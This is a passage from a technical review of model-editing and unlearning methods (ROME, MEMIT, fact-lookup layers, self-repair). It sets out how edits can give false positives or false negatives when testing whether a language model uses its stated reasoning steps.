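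The best method also depended on the training objective. Projected Causal, which selects columns by a causal criterion, ranked first of ten methods with NPO but eighth with SimNPO. If the best place to intervene changes with the objective, it doesn't depend only on the fact.

### Fact-lookup layers

The strongest evidence for localisation comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning*, by Guo, Syed and colleagues. Causal tracing and similar methods select components by their effect on the final output, which can favour components that turn a fact into an answer after the model has retrieved it. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact, which they call fact-lookup layers.

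For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes to predict the sport from the hidden states and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For CounterFact, which has too many possible answers for such probes, they identified the components that directly affect the output, then selected the MLP layers that contribute most to the output through those components.

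In one experiment, researchers made models forget the sport of every basketball player, then tested the models with the kind of prompt used in training and with multiple-choice questions. The localised and random parameter sets were the same size.

| Parameters trained | Basketball players still correct, usual prompt | Basketball players still correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
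| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

The difference between 11.0% and 82.2% is weaker evidence than it seems. With random components, the model still gave the right sport 95.2% of the time on the usual prompt, so the unlearning had failed even before the multiple-choice test. One reason may be that Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings for causal tracing, fact-lookup layers and the whole model, but reused those for causal tracing when they trained random components. Wang and Veitch's experiment gives reason to watch for this problem.

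The comparison with attribution patching is more informative. Both methods removed the facts completely or almost completely on the usual prompt, but training the components chosen by attribution patching left most of the facts accessible through multiple-choice questions. Training all MLP layers or the whole model brought multiple-choice accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. The fact-lookup result is below that level, perhaps because the model had learned to avoid the word "basketball", so it doesn't show that this method removed more knowledge than training the whole model did.

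Their edits provide a fairer comparison with random parameters. When they replaced athletes' sports or CounterFact answers with false ones, all choices of parameters worked about equally well on the usual prompts. On multiple-choice questions, edits to fact-lookup layers carried over best, ahead of edits to random components and random MLP layers. For individual athletes, the model gave the new answer over 40% more often after these edits than after those made with the other main methods. Editing any of many places can therefore change the answer to the training prompt, but the change carries over to other questions much better from some layers than from others.

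Guo and colleagues also trained a mask to choose which weights to set to zero within each set of components. This is closer to pure destruction because it can't write arbitrary new values. When causal tracing or attribution patching chose the components, removing fewer weights was enough to stop the model from naming basketball on the usual prompt. But only the mask in the fact-lookup layers also removed the answers to multiple-choice questions. This supports the idea that location matters more for destroying a behaviour than for changing one output.

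Retraining gave a less clear result. The researchers taught the edited models the correct sports of half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits based on causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to fact-lookup layers. However, edits to random components, random MLP layers and the whole model were competitive with edits to fact-lookup layers, so fact-lookup layers had a large advantage over causal tracing but not over a random choice. On CounterFact, the models recovered at most 7% after any of the edits.

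Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, also report good results with causal localisation, but for broad capabilities rather than single facts. Their method, LOCUS, puts activations from a harmless question into a run on a hazardous one, and vice versa. This tests both whether each module is necessary for the hazardous answer and whether it is sufficient. In Qwen3-8B, changing 1% of the weights lowered accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons from 62.1% to 41.2%. Changing 5% lowered it only slightly more, to 38.8%, and did more damage to other abilities. At a similar level of forgetting, LOCUS kept 95.8% of the model's general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent on the whole model. But LOCUS also steers its changes away from directions that matter to other abilities, so localisation may not explain all of the difference. The causal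 effects were only partly concentrated, with the top 20% of modules accounting for about 58% of the total.

### Choosing parameters to test a reasoning step

An experimenter can start by intervening on the parameters that localisation identifies, but can't assume that the model stores the step's knowledge there or that unlearning will work best there. A peak in a causal trace is an especially weak reason to choose a layer. For simple facts about a named subject, the layers that add the fact to the subject's representation are a better choice. No comparable evidence exists for plans, inferences or calculations, which make up much of a typical chain of thought.

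The choice of layers may matter for a test like FUR because it trains on one kind of text and tests on another. It trains the model to be less likely to write "The Burj Khalifa is located in the UAE", then tests it on the question of which country has the tallest building. If the training only suppresses the word "UAE" in that sentence, the direct answer may stay the same even though the model relies on the stored fact. The results on multiple-choice questions suggest that this is more likely when some layers are trained than others. An experimenter should therefore check whether the model has lost the fact in several formats, including multiple choice, before interpreting an unchanged answer.

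Random layers need their own learning rate and number of training steps. For both random and localised layers, the experimenter should choose these settings by how well the model unlearns the reasoning step and its paraphrases, with a limit on general damage. Choosing them by how often the final answer changes would invalidate the comparison, because training can make many locations produce a desired output, as it did with the random attention heads.

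Testing for the fact in several formats also helps to interpret an effect that appears only at the localised site. If editing the random site removed only the trained sentence, but editing the localised site removed the fact in every format, the difference in effect is evidence that the answer depends on the fact and not just on the sentence's wording.

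## Damage, surviving facts and alternative routes after an edit

Even an edit at a well-chosen site can mislead an experimenter. The answer may change although the model never used the step's knowledge (a false positive), or it may stay the same although the model did use it (a false negative). Both errors have several known causes, most of which leave traces an experimenter can look for.

### Edits that break the model

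An edit can produce a false positive simply by breaking the model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to edit each of the 21,919 facts in CounterFact, starting each time from the original model. A single edit ruined the model in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. After the worst edit to GPT-J, its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to chance.

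They found these cases by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of ordinary text. GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to more than 184,000 after that edit. Checking a few unrelated facts was a less reliable way to detect damage. One edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity to 6,275 but left the tested unrelated answers unchanged, while another changed those answers but left the model otherwise intact.

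On a four-option question, a model reduced to guessing changes its answer about three times out of four. These changes would count as evidence that the step mattered in a test that accepts any new answer. Requiring a specific new answer, such as "Spain" for the Burj Khalifa, would exclude most of them.

The fault lies in ROME's code, not in its derivation. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code mixes two keys. One is the averaged key $k_*$, which comes from the subject with random text in front of it. The other, $k_u$, comes from the prompt without any added text. The code computes

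$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_u}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_u}$$

whereas the derivation uses $k_*$ throughout. With a single key, the denominator is always positive. With two different keys, it can come close to zero, which makes the change to the weights enormous.

In the worked example used earlier for ROME, $W$ is the identity matrix, $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $v_* = (3, 1)$. Suppose that $k_u = (1, -0.2)$. The denominator is then $0.25 - 0.2 = 0.05$, and

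$$\Lambda = \frac{(2,\ 1.2)}{0.05} = (40,\ 24), \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 40 \\ 6 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix still maps $k_u$ to exactly $(3, 1)$, so the layer gives the desired output for the prompt. But the outputs for the two old keys move by about 12 and 47, compared with 0.4 and 1.6 when ROME uses one key.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured an average denominator of 0.04 for harmful edits in GPT-2 XL and 9.60 for normal ones. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the". The first token can't attend to any other, and its internal representation differs greatly from those of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject means it is no longer the first token, so the keys with and without that text no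 longer resemble each other. Reasoning steps often begin with their subject, so a step such as "Dubai is in the UAE" could cause this problem if the tokenizer keeps "Dubai" whole. Llama 2 normally avoids the problem because its tokenizer puts a special token first. Its 21 failures had subjects ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and remain unexplained.

Gupta and colleagues' r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, which prevents the collapse. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, its efficacy was 97.9%, compared with 62.4% for the original code, so the bug probably explains some of ROME's reputation for failing on long sequences of edits. r-ROME's neighbourhood score was still only 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when they made each edit separately.

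The repair can also turn a false positive into a false negative, because it can stop the edit from working. When Yang and colleagues repeated the harmful edits with consistent keys, perplexity stayed near its original level, but only 5% of the edits worked in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. The subject still came first in the test prompts, so its key did not match the one used for the edit. Adding random text before the prompt raised the success rate to 100% in both models, though at most a third of the edits carried over to paraphrases.

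For one new fact with key $k$, MEMIT's formula divides by $1 + k^\top C_0^{-1}k$, which can't fall below 1, so it avoids the vanishing denominator. Damage can still accumulate over successive edits. Yang and colleagues collected the 107 facts that had broken at least one model and used MEMIT to edit them one after another in Llama 2. Perplexity rose from 37 to about 68,500, compared with about 100 after 107 ordinary edits. AlphaEdit and its successors mainly address this accumulation.

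Measuring perplexity on a few dozen ordinary sentences takes little compute, so the experimenter can check for collapse after every edit. The size of the weight change is an even earlier warning, because the harmful edits changed the matrix far more than the others did.

### Distorted relations between entities

A model may write fluent text after an edit and still have lost facts related to the edited one. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a two-layer transformer trained on an invented world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three separate circular orders. A fact might state which entity comes two places clockwise from another in the first circle. After training, the model's hidden states also formed rings, and it could answer questions about combinations of relations that were not in its training data.

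Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace the correct entity in one fact with another that was one to four places away. They measured the distortion of the hidden states by

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

where $D$ is the table of distances between all pairs of entities. The results below are for facts from a circle that the editing procedure was supposed to protect.

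| Places between old and new entity | Fall in recall | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | 66.7 points | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 points | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 points | 27.3 |

A distortion of 20.8 means that the distances, taken together, grew to at least about 20 times their original size. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. The link between edit distance and distortion also appeared with other editing methods.

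Such a small model has little capacity to absorb an edit, so these figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a large one. In Llama 3 8B, Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. When the inserted answers were further from the truth, the ring of months deformed more and the model scored lower on a general reasoning test. The decline was gradual and followed 36 edits rather than one. Accuracy fell as distortion increased, but a larger edit could cause both without one causing the other.

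This complicates the choice of a false object. Spain rules out lucky guesses about the Burj Khalifa better than Qatar does, but a more distant object may do more damage. An experimenter could make each edit in a separate copy of the model and check whether each copy gives its own target answer. The held-out questions should cover the subject's other properties, its neighbours and the new object, for example by asking for the capital of Spain. Questions drawn at random from a benchmark are unlikely to cover these.

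### A new answer to every question

An edit can also make the new object too dominant. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that unedited GPT-2 XL gave the correct objects of 1,000 facts an average probability of 4.5%. The model gave the new, false objects an average of 86.6% after ROME edits and 61.4% after MEMIT edits.

Such a strong association can affect unrelated answers. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting text about an edited subject into an unrelated prompt pushed the model's answer towards the new object. In the running example, a model might answer "Spain" to any question that asks for a country once "Burj Khalifa" is in its context. Written reasoning makes this more likely because the model usually names the building before it answers.

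A question that names the subject but requires a different answer can reveal this. One example is "In which country is the firm that designed the Burj Khalifa based?", to which the model should answer the United States. If it says "Spain", then its answer of "Spain" to the original question is weak evidence that it combined two facts. A gentler edit may avoid the problem. ROME's search for $v_*$ could stop once the new object is about as likely as the old one was, although the edit might then carry over less well to other wordings.

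### The old fact survives

False negatives can arise when an edit hides the old fact without removing it. Holmov and colleagues tested for this with a mask $M$, a grid of ones and zeros the same shape as the edited matrix $W'$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, $W' \odot M$, deletes the weights where the mask is zero and leaves the others at their edited values. They trained the mask to make the original object more likely than the new one while deleting few weights and keeping the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

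Many edits share a single mask, which Holmov and colleagues trained on 3,000 edits to different facts across ten relations and tested on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. The table gives the test results.

| Edits | Weights deleted | Original object more likely than the new one | Same top prediction as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
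| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original object in at most 7.2% of cases. For MEMIT, the mask covered only one of the edited layers.

The mask wasn't trained on the test facts, so it can't simply have restored them one at a time. It may have learned which objects are common for each of the ten relations, but that would hardly explain why the top prediction matched the unedited model's so often. Most of the old facts must have survived the edit in some form. The experiment doesn't show where, because the mask leaves most of the edited matrix and every other layer in place.

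Holmov and colleagues say the edits work through overattention, in which the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, later attention layers pick it up, and it overrides the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the new object as it usually did to the original one, and the mask removed this spike along with much of the attention that followed. But these measurements don't show that edits work through an abnormal mechanism. If attention normally copies facts from the subject to the end of the prompt, as Meng and colleagues proposed, any strong edit would increase attention's contribution.

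Applying the mask while ROME made its edits lowered their success rate from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits need the masked weights. ROME clearly depends on those weights, but 38% of its edits still succeeded, and a method designed to work around the mask might do better. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

A surviving fact matters most when the test question doesn't trigger the edit. This can happen with a two-hop question if the model identifies the Burj Khalifa only after the edited layer has run. The answer then stays the same, which looks like evidence that the model never needed the fact.

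Unlearning leaves the same uncertainty. Tutek and colleagues aim to make a step less likely but still possible, because driving its probability to zero would probably harm the model's fluency. Some of the step's content may therefore remain available when the model answers directly.

Relearning speed can help show whether a fact survived an edit. The experimenter either trains the edited model briefly on other true facts and sees whether the old one returns, or counts how many updates on the old fact restore its original probability. If the edited model needs far fewer updates than a model that never knew the fact, it probably kept much of the fact. Fast recovery doesn't prove that the model could use the fact before retraining, so this check can explain a negative result but can't overturn it.

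### Synonyms and reversed statements

An edit may also change a fact only for the wording used in the edit. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it recommended a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" or "odontalgia". After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

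Niu and colleagues tested both failures on larger sets of facts. For synonyms, they changed a person's field, for example from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model now called the person a linguist. For reversal, they used countries and their capitals. ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the original statements in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but scored much lower on synonyms and reversals. They also cite an evaluation in which editing methods scored about 90% on rephrased prompts but only about 50% on questions that required a further inference from the new fact.

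They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The reversal results alone don't establish this. A model may have learned "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" as separate associations, in which case an edit to one can work correctly and still leave the other unchanged. The failure with synonyms is harder to explain this way, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing.

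Under either explanation, an edit meant to test a reasoning step may leave some of the step's knowledge intact. A model asked about the tallest building might reach the UAE through an association from the country to its famous skyscraper, which an edit to "The Burj Khalifa is located in" would not change. Besides rewording the question about the single fact, the experimenter should therefore replace the subject with a synonym or description, and ask for the fact in reverse, with a prompt such as "The tallest building in the UAE is". Mixed results would mean that the edit changed only part of the knowledge in the step.

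### Components that take over

When an intervention disables the part of a model that supplied a fact, other parts may compensate within the same run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. For each layer, they measured how much its own output raised the logit of the model's preferred answer (its direct effect) and compared this with how far the logit fell when they replaced the layer's output.

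Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off components during training, can't explain this compensation because the model was trained without it.

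Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for individual attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text as well as on facts. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

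Some self-repair happens without a backup component, because the model rescales the final hidden state according to that state's size before computing logits. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the head was removed, so an experimenter can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

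Layers can also counteract each other when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the hidden state. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, and the strength of the reversal scaled with the size of that addition. Disabling a layer in such a model would presumably also remove the correction that normally follows it, so the net loss would be smaller than the layer's own contribution. GPT-2, which much of the early editing research used, did not show this pattern.

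These experiments changed activations, so they don't show how strongly a model compensates for an edit to its weights. ROME's search for $v_*$ runs through the whole model, so it must already overcome any compensation on the prompt used for the edit, but the model may compensate differently on the question being tested. To check, the experimenter can record what later components contribute before the edit and hold them at those values afterwards. If the model still gives its original answer only when these components are free to respond, it has compensated, and the unchanged answer doesn't mean that the edited part was unimportant.

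### A second route to the same answer

A model may also have had two sound routes to the answer before the edit. It could recall directly that the Burj Khalifa is in the UAE, or recall that it is in Dubai and that Dubai is in the UAE. If the answer stays the same after one route is removed, removing both together can show whether the other route was the reason. The probabilities in this example are invented.

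| Content unlearned | Probability of "UAE" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| The Burj Khalifa is in the UAE | 0.75 |
| Dubai is in the UAE | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.20 |
| The Burj Khalifa is in the UAE, plus an irrelevant sentence | 0.72 |

Unlearning the two facts separately lowers the probability by 0.05 and 0.02. Unlearning them together lowers it by 0.60, which is 0.53 more than the sum. Adding an irrelevant sentence to what is unlearned has little effect, so the large fall doesn't come just from unlearning twice as much. A test of single steps would have classified both facts as unused.

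This check soon requires many tests, since a chain with eight steps has 28 pairs. It also finds only the routes that the experimenter thinks of. If the chain never mentions Dubai, pairing its steps won't reveal the route through Dubai, so the experimenter has to propose that fact.

### Which checks the published tests ran

FUR is the main published test that changes weights to examine a model's own reasoning steps. The table compares its controls with the checks described above.

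| Possible error | Check | FUR's controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model has collapsed | Perplexity, general benchmarks, size of the weight change | MMLU, for steps from ten chains |
| Related facts are distorted | Held-out questions about the same entities | 20 random questions from the same dataset |
| The new answer appears everywhere | Questions that name the subject but need another answer | Not applicable, since FUR inserts no new answer |
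| The old fact survives | Other question formats, relearning speed | Only the probability of the original sentence |
| The change is tied to one wording or direction | Paraphrases, synonyms, reversed statements | None |
| Other components take over | Hold later components at their earlier values | None |
| A second route exists | Unlearn several facts together | None |

Zaman and Srivastava used FUR on chains that omitted a hint and added a test of the written text, but that test doesn't address these gaps. Mitsuhashi and colleagues added irrelevant and shuffled sentences, which help detect false positives but not false negatives.

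FUR's check for general damage is also too small to find rare failures reliably. It uses ten chains, which give about 50 unlearned models. If unlearning ruined a model as rarely as ROME ruined GPT-2 XL, in about 0.35% of cases, a sample of 50 would have only about a 16% chance of including a ruined model. Perplexity takes little enough compute to measure on every model whose answer changed. Relearning and joint unlearning are slower checks, worth running mainly where the answer stayed the same.
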